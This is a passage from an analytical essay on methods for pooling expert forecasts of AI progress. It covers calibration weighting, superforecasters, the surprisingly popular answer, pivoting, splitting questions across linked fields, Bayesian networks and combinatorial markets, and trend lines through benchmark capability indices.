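The strongest objection to using the model for AI is that the test questions may share common drivers, while the calibration score assumes they are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts who answered related questions. Only 5% of them should have scored below 0.05, but in the worst case 68% did. In three real studies, of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 related questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones.

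Suppose the organiser tests a panel on last year's benchmark scores in mathematics, hacking and programming. If a new training method raised all three, well-calibrated experts who didn't foresee it would forecast too low on most questions and seem unskilled. Someone who always expects fast progress would do well on the test, get extra weight, and keep it in a year when progress stalled.

A cutoff makes such mistakes worse because it often leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, and the model gave one expert 98% of the weight. In Calleo's simulations, pools with the best-scoring cutoff did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Pools without a cutoff had errors roughly 13–19% lower than equal weights, so a panel forecasting AI progress should probably leave the cutoff out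 if it tries the model.

The panel would also need test questions in every field. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced selection of these when a study covers several disciplines, or a separate panel for each discipline. They also recommend at least 15 test questions, so a panelist scored separately in five fields would have to answer at least 75 before making any forecasts. They add that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields.

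*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tests weights that differ by subject, with language models as the experts. A single weight per model worked well when the model's reliability was similar across subjects. Cooke's subject-specific weights were most useful when the pool contained unreliable models. The reliability of human specialists probably varies much more across fields than that of language models, so subject-specific weights should help more with human experts. But the models were answering questions, and forecasting AI progress may be different.

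### Choosing people by their record

An organiser can also pick people who have forecast well before, instead of setting a test. The best-known case is Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA. It started with more than 3,000 members of the public and selected the most accurate, known as superforecasters. Colson and Cooke see this as an extreme form of performance weighting, one that gives zero weight to 98% of the participants.

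Organisers have tried this on AI questions more than any other method here. XPT and LEAP recruited superforecasters, and Metaculus gives more weight to people with good records in one of its pooled forecasts. The results are mixed. In XPT, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on questions about fast AI progress. Superforecasters predicted the result of the laboratory trial more accurately than the virologists did.

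The IARPA tournament may not have selected for the skill needed to forecast a jump in AI ability. On geopolitical questions, the dramatic outcome usually doesn't happen, so a forecaster who stays near the base rate tends to score well. When AI ability jumps, the base rate misleads. Someone with a good record on elections and border disputes also has no particular reason to know that a new training method works wherever a computer can check the answer.

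A record on AI jumps themselves would be better, but it takes a long time to build. Suppose each of a series of possible jumps has a 20% chance of happening. One forecaster understands this and always says 20%, while another always says 2%. The first has the better Brier score on average, 0.16 against 0.19. But the second scores better whenever fewer than about 11% of the jumps happen, which can easily occur in a short series:

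| Settled questions | Chance that the worse forecaster has the better record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | 5% |

These figures assume that the jumps are independent. If one training method determines the answers to ten questions, those questions provide little more evidence than one. An organiser who wanted separate track records for mathematics, security and virology would need dozens of settled questions in each field, spread over several years.

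### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a rule that needs no test questions or past record. Everyone answers a yes-or-no question and also predicts what share of the group will answer yes. The rule picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. If 30% of a panel say a jump is coming, and the panel on average expected 15% to say so, the rule picks yes, although 70% said no.

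To see why this can be right, suppose everyone on a large panel knows that 30% of them will see convincing signs if a jump is coming, and that 5% will mistakenly see such signs if it isn't. Everyone starts by giving the jump a one-in-three chance. Panelists who see signs raise this to 75% and answer yes. The others lower it to 27% and answer no. The yes group expects about 24% of the panel to say yes, and the no group expects about 12%, so the average prediction is about 15%. The actual share is 30%, which is possible only if the jump is coming. Neither the median forecast (27%) nor the mean (41%) would have revealed this.

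In this example, people who answered yes also expected more of the others to answer yes. Psychologists have found that people do treat their own answer as a clue to everyone else's, and *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) relies on this finding.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everybody to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes, so "no" gets more votes than predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, since the two groups are about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues also proved that votes and confidence alone can't always reveal the right answer, even if everyone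 reasons perfectly.

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions with confidence ratings, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 48% fewer errors than the majority on questions about state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

The study of art prices is closest to forecasting a jump. Professionals and laypeople guessed the market price of 90 artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals priced it that high only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and had allowed for it, so the majority vote counted that shared knowledge once per voter. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

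A panel on AI could use the rule on a question that won't settle for decades. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking which answer is more likely given current evidence, since the rule can't supply evidence that nobody has. If an exciting rumour misled 30% of the panel into voting yes when everyone expected 5%, the rule would wrongly pick yes. Predictions of other people's votes are probably most reliable within one field, since virologists, for example, have some idea of what other virologists think. Someone who wants a particular answer to win could also predict too few votes for it, though Prelec has designed a payment scheme to discourage this.

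### Forecasts of other people's forecasts

The surprisingly popular rule chooses between answers, but most AI questions ask for a date or a score. The management researchers Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a similar method for numbers, called pivoting. Each person gives a forecast and also predicts the average of the others' forecasts. The organiser then moves the average forecast away from the average prediction. In the simplest version the move equals the gap between them:

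pivoted forecast = average forecast + (average forecast − average prediction)

In the index example, everyone knows evidence worth 10 points, and the three specialists forecast 16, 15 and 11. None of them can guess the others' private evidence, so each predicts that the others will say 10. The average forecast is 14, and pivoting adds the 4-point gap between 14 and 10 to reach 18. Someone with all the evidence would say 22. When people's private evidence is separate, this simple version of pivoting is exact for two people and too cautious for larger groups, but it is less likely than a bigger correction to overshoot when their evidence overlaps. Unlike ordinary extremizing, pivoting doesn't require the organiser to know the starting point, because the organiser can get it from the predictions.

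In a model by Frongillo and colleagues, one carefully chosen question per person is enough to recover everything the group knows. The organiser puts the experts in order and asks each how much they would add to the total they expect from the people before them. The mathematician goes first and says 16. The security researcher's own forecast is 15, and he expects the mathematician to have said 10, so he adds 5. The virologist's forecast is 11, and she expects the first two answers to total 10, so she adds 1. The answers add up to a group forecast of 22. Nobody has to see anyone else's answer, and the organiser can design payments that make honesty each expert's best choice if the others are honest too.

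These questions become hard in a large group, because the last of 340 panelists would have to think about what 339 others know. Frongillo and colleagues therefore also studied simpler questions that each involve only two people, such as what one expert thinks another will forecast. The table shows how much of the squared error the best formula of their kind can be sure to remove:

| Experts | Own forecasts only | Also questions about one other person |
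|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 98% |
| 101 | 4% | 14% |

Asking only some of the panel doesn't avoid the problem. An organiser who can ask only 34 questions of a panel of 340 experts can be sure of removing only a tenth of the error, because each expert who isn't asked may know something that nobody else does.

Extra questions can also reveal evidence that matters only in combination. Suppose again that a jump in hacking ability requires two facts, each with a 10% chance of being true, and that the training researcher and the security researcher have each confirmed one. Both forecast 10%. If each knows what the other is checking, each expects the other's forecast to average 1%, because there is a 90% chance that the other's fact is false and the forecast is 0%. The organiser sees two forecasts ten times higher than expected. Pivoting raises the pooled forecast only to 19%, but the surprise is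 a good reason to put the two researchers in touch.

XPT collected predictions of other people's forecasts on AI questions, though its organisers used them to decide payments. Whether such predictions would improve a forecast depends on whether people know which of their evidence is private. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who gave AI a 40% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2030, was surprised that other panelists gave so little weight to Demis Hassabis's remark. If the organisers had asked him to predict their median, he would probably have said more than the actual 20%. If most people who took the remark seriously had also overestimated the median, the average prediction could have been higher than the average forecast, and pivoting would have moved the panel further from the right answer.

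## Splitting a question by field and recombining the answers

Weights are useful when several people answer the same question. An organiser can instead ask each specialist about their own field, so that a virologist has to forecast only virology, and then combine the forecasts to answer the broad question. The right way to combine them depends on how much AI's abilities in different fields rise together.

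### Five forecasts of 10%

Suppose five specialists, in mathematics, programming, security, virology and robotics, each correctly give a 10% chance to a jump in their own field this year. If the fields are independent, the chance of no jumps is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one is 41%. The chance that all five jump is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But if a common driver, such as a new training method, moves either all five fields or none, the chance of at least one jump and the chance of five are both 10%.

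Something in between is more realistic. Suppose a driver has a 10% chance of arriving this year, and each field has a 55% chance of a jump if the driver arrives and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each specialist should still give a 10% chance of a jump in their field, since 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%.

| Link between the fields | At least one jump | Three or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
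| A driver raises each field's chance from 5% to 55% | 30% | 6% | 0.5% |
| A driver moves all five fields or none | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The specialists' forecasts are the same in every row, so asking them to think harder about their own fields wouldn't show which row is right. The most worrying row depends on how many jumps someone can cope with. Independent fields are the worst case for someone who must respond to any jump, but a common driver is worse for someone who could cope with one jump but not five.

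The link between fields also determines how forecasters should react to news. If the fields are independent, a jump in mathematics gives the virologist no reason to change her forecast. With the driver from the middle row, the same jump implies a 55% chance that the driver has arrived, so she should raise her forecast from 10% to 32.5% before anything has happened in virology.

No specialist studies how strongly progress in the different fields is correlated. A virologist can judge whether a better model would help with failed cell cultures, but not how likely AI labs are to find a better training method. People who train models know more about that, but their employers may not let them discuss it. The historical record is also too small to measure how often jumps coincide, since five fields that each have a 10% chance of a jump per year would produce only about five jumps in ten years.

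### The latest of several dates

Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Suppose the mathematician, the security researcher and the virologist expect AI to match experts in their own fields in 2027, 2029 and 2040, respectively. The combined answer for when AI will match experts in all three fields is 2040. The median, 2029, and the mean, 2032, are both too early.

Uncertainty makes the combined date later still, unless the fields move together. Suppose each of the five specialists expects AI to match experts in their field between the start of 2030 and the start of 2050, with every date equally likely, so each forecast has a median of 2040. If the fields are independent, the chance that AI has matched experts in all five reaches 50% when the chance for each field is 87%, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. That happens in 2047, while the median date for the first of the five is 2032. If all five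 fields reach that point at the same time, both medians are 2040.

To answer a survey question about "everything", each respondent has to work out the latest of many dates in their head. This may help explain why AI Impacts' dates for all tasks and for all occupations are decades apart.

### Conditional forecasts and trees

Forecasters can express a link between fields directly by giving conditional probabilities. In the five-field example, the organiser could ask people who train models how likely the driver is, and ask each specialist for the chance of a jump in their field with and without it. That takes 11 numbers instead of five, but each comes from someone with relevant expertise. Without assuming that the fields are linked only through the driver, the organiser would need 31 numbers to cover every combination of the five jumps.

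Metaculus offers conditional questions, which pair a yes-or-no "parent" question with a "child" question. Forecasters answer the child question twice, once for each possible answer to the parent. *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions* gives the example of forecasting when people will reach Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit and if it doesn't. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because only one of the conditions comes true.

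Knowing which conditions to ask about is harder. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some of these chances assumed that another event had happened first, so the answers formed a tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions.

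Eight superforecasters then rated the questions by value of information, meaning how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. A question about a dramatic event rates poorly if the event almost certainly won't happen. Suppose the virologist gives a jump a 10% chance. Learning whether an event with a 1% chance happens would change her forecast by about 1.6 points on average, if the event would raise it to 90%. Learning whether an event with a 50% chance happens would change her forecast by 5 points, if the answer would move it to either 15% or 5%.

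Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. That figure is rough, because only eight people rated the questions and all were fairly sceptical about AI risk. The highest-rated question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, also came from the interviews but settles by 2050. It reached 6.3% of the maximum possible value, so its answer would still leave most of the raters' uncertainty in place. The best question from the sites reached 0.28%.

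Nobody has used the method on cross-field jumps, but it seems well suited to them. A virologist asked to name an event that would change her forecast may well name one outside virology, and the organiser can then ask the right specialist about it. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests an easier approach, in which forecasters adopt someone else's breakdown of a question and fill in their own probabilities. The virologist could use the training researcher's account of what drives progress instead of inventing her own.

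### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a probability for each event given the events that point to it. In the five-field example, an arrow runs from the driver to each field, and no arrow joins mathematics to virology. By leaving out that arrow, we assume that once we know whether the driver has arrived, learning of a jump in mathematics doesn't change the probability of a jump in virology. Leaving out arrows reduces the number of forecasts needed, but any of these assumptions may be false.

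DAGGRE, a forecasting project at George Mason University, tried such networks on geopolitical questions. Berea, Maxwell and Twardy (2012), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets*, describe one for whether Greece would leave the European Union by June 1, 2012. Greece could withdraw, or the other members could eject it by unanimous vote. The modellers started with a 20% chance that Germany would vote to eject Greece and a 90% chance that the others would follow Germany's vote, so ejection started at 18%. Giving each country an independent 20% chance would have made ejection look practically impossible.

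People with different knowledge could forecast different parts of the question. Traders on DAGGRE's market forecast a Greek withdrawal, Germany's vote and the main question, and the network calculated its own answer to the main question from the other two forecasts. The network's Brier score was 0.00003, against 0.0025 for the market's direct forecast (lower is better). But any method that pushed the forecast towards zero would have scored better than the market, because the market didn't accept forecasts below 1%, traders had already put the chance below 10%, and Greece stayed. With the same 1% floor, the network scored 0.00012.

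When DAGGRE asked the question again with a deadline in 2013, the network's forecast was more cautious than the traders'. Berea and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network was flawed, traders had neglected the smaller questions, or traders held contradictory beliefs. The modellers had set the 90% link using their own judgement, and traders couldn't change it.

### Markets in combinations

A combinatorial market also lets traders bet on the links between fields. Hanson proposed such markets in the paper that introduced his automated market maker. Suppose the market gives a virology jump a 10% chance whether or not mathematics jumps, but the virologist believes in the driver from the middle row of the table. She thinks the chance is 32.5% if mathematics jumps and 7.5% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is still 10%.

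With the sponsor's parameter b at 100, she can raise the virology forecast that assumes a mathematics jump from 10% to 32.5%. She gains 118 points if both fields jump and loses 29 if only mathematics does. The market cancels the bet if mathematics doesn't jump. She can also lower the forecast that assumes no mathematics jump from 10% to 7.5%, and she loses 29 points on that bet if only virology jumps. She can't lose both bets, so she needs only 29 points to cover them. In *SciCast*, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) explain how software can find such cases, so that traders don't tie up more points than they could lose.

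Her bets leave the overall price for virology at 10%. But once the mathematics question settles as "yes", the price moves to 32.5%, even if no virologist has read the news. Forecasts from a survey or Delphi panel don't update this way unless somebody asks everyone again.

The obstacle is the number of combinations, which has 241 digits for 800 yes-or-no questions. Pennock (2012) notes in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* that calculating exact prices is #P-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The usual remedy is to store the prices as a Bayesian network, which makes the market practical but limits the links between questions that people can bet on. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016) explain in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that every added link increases computing time, and that deleting one can leave traders with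 bets they can't sell. Hanson wrote in *We Can Do Low Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, that his team was far from a satisfactory way to let users edit the links. Cross-field jumps often involve links that nobody had thought of, and these were therefore the hardest to bet on.

The projects' results are respectable but provide little evidence about the effect of linking questions. DAGGRE was one of five teams in the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. The team then moved to science and technology to make better use of linked questions, according to *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting* (2013), a notice from the AI safety institute MIRI. Its successor, SciCast, ran until 2015 with over 10,000 users and about 800 questions. Users made about 200 forecasts a day, or about one per question every four days.

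IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that SciCast, which IARPA funded, beat accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%". That figure is the best result, not the average, and it doesn't separate the benefit of linking questions from the benefit of having a large crowd. Laskey and colleagues found that small payments for taking part produced large spikes in activity, while badges and thank-you notes did little. A sponsor who wants specialists to supply links between questions will probably have to pay them.

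### Attack models that start from a benchmark score

The cybersecurity experts who used the IDEA protocol filled in part of a Bayesian network. Murray and colleagues built nine such networks, each for one kind of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. Expected yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. An attempt succeeds only if it completes a series of steps, such as breaking in and then moving through the victim's computer network.

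Multiplying the steps' average chances would give the wrong answer, because the attackers' AI affects all of them. For example, suppose an attack has five steps, and the AI is equally likely to be weak or strong. With a weak AI each step succeeds 50% of the time, and with a strong one 90%. Each step's average chance is therefore 70%, and multiplying the five averages gives 17%. But the attack works 3% of the time with the weak AI and 59% with the strong one, which averages 31%.

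Murray and colleagues deal with this by putting a benchmark score at the top of the network, where the five-field example has its driver. Experts estimate the chance of each step for an AI with a given score, assuming the previous step has succeeded. Anyone who follows AI progress can supply the score, as a single value or a spread of possible values.

An error in the score affects every estimate that depends on it. AI Digest's survey forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, so a damage estimate based on it would have greatly understated attackers' abilities. The network also leaves out any ability that its benchmarks don't measure. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so they used the hacking benchmarks for that too, and their estimates would not change if AI became much more persuasive.

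Adding benchmarks multiplies the number of estimates each expert has to make. With two five-level benchmarks instead of one, each factor would have 25 combinations to consider instead of 5, and each expert would have to make 250 estimates instead of 50.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage. In the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models that stood in for experts, which often gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates and so cut off the high-damage extremes. In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, they expected a much larger rise in damage than the language models did, in places more than ten times as large. This gap alone is a good reason to follow Murray and colleagues' advice against basing decisions on the exact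 numbers.

### Where the disagreement lies

Splitting a question can also show which part of it people disagree about. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this shortly after the release of GPT-5, with 8 experts on forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters. They asked whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts both computing power and better algorithms. A model with twice the computing power, and algorithms that need half as much computing power to do the same work, has four times the effective compute.

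The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR told them to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. Most of the gap disappeared, so the two groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would soon be able to do such projects. A forecaster whose estimate is 8% overall and 18% if AI has this ability can put the chance of the ability at no more than about 44%, since 0.44 × 18% is about 8%.

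The superforecasters and experts disagreed about what faster progress would do to the world. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. According to their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on this, so the disagreement was partly about what the condition meant. The result is only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

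The groups also agreed that post-training was the stage most likely to speed up a great deal. Since then, OpenAI's pretraining loss has begun falling about seven times as fast. Loss is a different measure from effective compute, and the question is still open, but the superforecasters' 8% now looks low.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, made a similar split for the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and forecast the American economy under each. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists answered:

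| Scenario | Average probability | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| No scenario assumed | | 2.5% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the economists' direct answer. If the chance of rapid progress were 40% instead of 14%, the weighted average would rise only to 2.7%. On these numbers, disagreement about AI progress barely changes the growth forecast.

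Karger and colleagues reached the same conclusion by splitting the variance of the economists' growth forecasts into four parts:

| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance is uncertainty that individual economists report. Disagreement between economists over how much growth a given scenario would bring accounts for 16.1 points, and disagreement over how likely the scenarios are accounts for only 0.3. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people disagree about AI rather than about economics.

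The 0.3 is small largely because the economists believe rapid progress would add only about one point to growth. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, the variance between scenarios is roughly 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, out of a total of 2.2. For someone who expects rapid progress to add ten points, the same formula gives 12, and the chance of rapid progress becomes the most important number in the forecast. For the late 2040s, the AI specialists expected 5.3% growth under rapid progress and the economists expected 3.5%. It isn't clear whose judgement to prefer, because growth is the economists' subject but none of them has studied an economy in which machines surpass people at most tasks.

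The scenarios also assume that the fields advance together. Each one combines research, programming, creative work and robotics, so "rapid" means large advances in all of them. Participants who expected large advances in mathematics but slow progress in robotics had to pick the closest scenario. Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from the descriptions mostly imagined faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics, and they think this had little effect on the variance. But the 14% isn't a forecast for any one field, and it can't be used to work out how likely the fields are to jump together.

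### What splitting costs

Few specialists will spend the time that detailed questions require. The economic survey took eight hours on average, and 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished it. The number of forecasts also grows quickly with the number of links. In the five-field example, each specialist must make two forecasts if there is one possible driver, four if there are two, and eight if there are three.

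Small errors multiply when the answer is a product. If ten factors are each 10% too high, their product is 2.6 times too high. Someone who is 95% sure of each of ten independent claims should be only 60% sure that all ten are true. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) accept that this difficulty partly applies to their own method, but argue that giving a range for every factor and carrying the ranges through the calculation makes confident conclusions possible. Ranges help with errors that differ from factor to factor, but they help much less if the same experts have underestimated every factor for the same reason.

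Leaving out a link between fields can distort the combined answer more than bad forecasts for the individual fields. In the five-field example with independent fields, doubling every specialist's forecast from 10% to 20% raises the chance of five jumps from 0.001% to 0.03%. Keeping the forecasts at 10% and adding the driver from the middle row raises it to 0.5%. A network without that driver would still produce a precise-looking answer, and checking the specialists' forecasts one by one would not reveal the omission.

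People also give conditional and unconditional answers that can't all be true. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 50% chance and forecasts growth in that scenario with a standard deviation of 3 points. That scenario alone contributes 0.5 × 3², or 4.5, to the overall variance. If the same economist's unconditional forecast has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the total variance is only 2.25. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the distributions that Karger and colleagues fitted to economists' answers were inconsistent in this way, and they left these out of the breakdown. Some of the inconsistencies may come from the fitted curves rather than the economists' beliefs.

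A combinatorial market avoids such contradictions because its software derives every price from one network. Overcoming Bias' *See Our Combo Markets* contrasts DAGGRE, one such market, with earlier markets that allowed large inconsistencies between related questions. Consistent prices can still be wrong, and surveys have the advantage that a contradiction shows the organiser where someone is confused.

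A panel that can't build a network could add one question, asking how likely it is that three or more of the five fields will jump this year. In the table, the specialists' separate forecasts of 10% are compatible with a chance anywhere from 0.9% to 10%, so the answer would show how strongly people expect the fields to be linked. The best people to ask are those who train models, since they know which methods work in several fields at once. The outcome is known within a year, but with chances this small it could take decades to learn whose answers were best.

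## Trend lines and language models as alternatives to a panel

An organiser who can't find the right specialists for a panel could instead extend a line through past test scores, or ask a language model trained on text about every field. Both can compete with a panel. In XPT, the median of everyone's forecasts didn't beat a formula that extended the current trend, and AI systems now forecast many ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters.

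### Extending a line

Suppose that in August 2025 the virologist wanted to know how capable AI would be the following June. She doesn't know how AI labs train their models, but she can look up Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. A straight line through these two scores reaches 162.4 on June 9, 2026. On that day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, a new record. The match is partly luck, since Epoch AI estimates that the model's true score is between 159 and 166.

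She could have made this forecast without hearing of any of the training methods the laboratories worked on in those ten months. The laboratories kept raising scores at about the same rate as before August 2025. A trend line can therefore reflect causes that nobody on a panel knows about, as long as those causes keep operating.

### Why scores rise together

A single index for each model makes sense only if a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* checks this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounts for about half the variation, and every test has a positive weight in it, including those in mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people's intelligence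 test scores, which they call *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the comparison to 39 models and 14 tests.

Epoch AI also compared how 17 tests rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

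These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that jumps in different fields coincide. Some of the tests cover models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. Scores in two fields could therefore be highly correlated even if a jump in one never coincided with a jump in the other.

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so laboratories work on all of them at once. A jump in mathematics would spread to virology by itself in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world a laboratory would also have to work on virology.

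The second-largest pattern in the scores is some evidence for the contingent world, though it is only borderline significant. Models at one end of it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at images and advanced mathematics, and the five furthest toward that end are all Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's choices about what to work on.

### Saturated tests and new abilities

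A line through the scores on a single test usually fails, because very weak models all score about 0% and very strong ones all score about 100%. To get around this, Epoch AI combined about 40 tests of different difficulty. It assumed that each model has a capability, that each test has a difficulty and a slope, and that the scores follow an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

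On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, steady progress produces these scores:

| Capability of the best model | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 130 | 2% |
| 140 | 12% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 160 | 88% |
| 170 | 98% |

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, each row is about nine months after the one above. A straight line through scores of 2% and 12% would give a forecast of 22% for the next row, but the score there is 50%. Todd made a similar mistake when he took low scores to mean that success was far off.

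New abilities are harder to forecast from trend lines because they have no past scores to extend. Nobody could have drawn a line through virology scores before SecureBio built its test. But we can use the formula to estimate a new test's difficulty from older models' scores. If two models with capabilities of 130 and 140 score 2% and 12%, the test's difficulty must be about 150, and the index's trend gives the date when AI should reach 50%. Virologists would have to write the questions and check the answers, but they wouldn't have to forecast anything. This method assumes that virology follows the index, which would be a safer assumption in the deep world than in the contingent one.

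Trend lines also depend on the choice of scale. Forecasters who extend METR's time horizon measure for software tasks usually treat each tenfold increase as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A line fitted while models were progressing through the easier range would be too steep for later models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

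### When the slope changes

The virologist's method would have failed if used a year earlier. In June 2024, the best model on the index was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. Models without reasoning training then gained about 6 points a year. Extending that pace to June 2026 gives 142, about 20 points below Claude Fable 5.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to early data, compared the curve's predictions with the next six months of results, then added another result to the data and repeated this. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

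That result doesn't help much with the next break, because nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before they existed. Even afterwards, a line needs several points, and the fourth reasoning model to set a record on the index came out in April 2025, seven months after the first. In simulated data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but the simulation had a single clean break.

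Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures on which it did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A virologist who saw the index accelerate and assumed that AI progress in virology had sped up too would have gone beyond the evidence.

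The industry's trend line also hides differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the pace of progress roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so anyone who counted two doublings for the whole industry would forecast progress twice as fast as it was. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late to adopt the training methods that had sped up OpenAI. If so, the new pace should hold steady, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the pace may keep rising.

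### Seven times faster

Pretraining loss is the most dramatic recent case. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), using the probability the model assigned to each word, or piece of a word, just before it appeared in a text the model hadn't seen. A lower loss is better. If the probabilities for three words are 50%, 25% and 80%, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or 0.77.

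Cotra and Denain took OpenAI's figures for the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code, and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that the newest model typically gives to the right next word used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%. Someone who extended the old line in February would have expected the loss to fall by about 0.02 by November, but the new line implies a fall of about 0.12.

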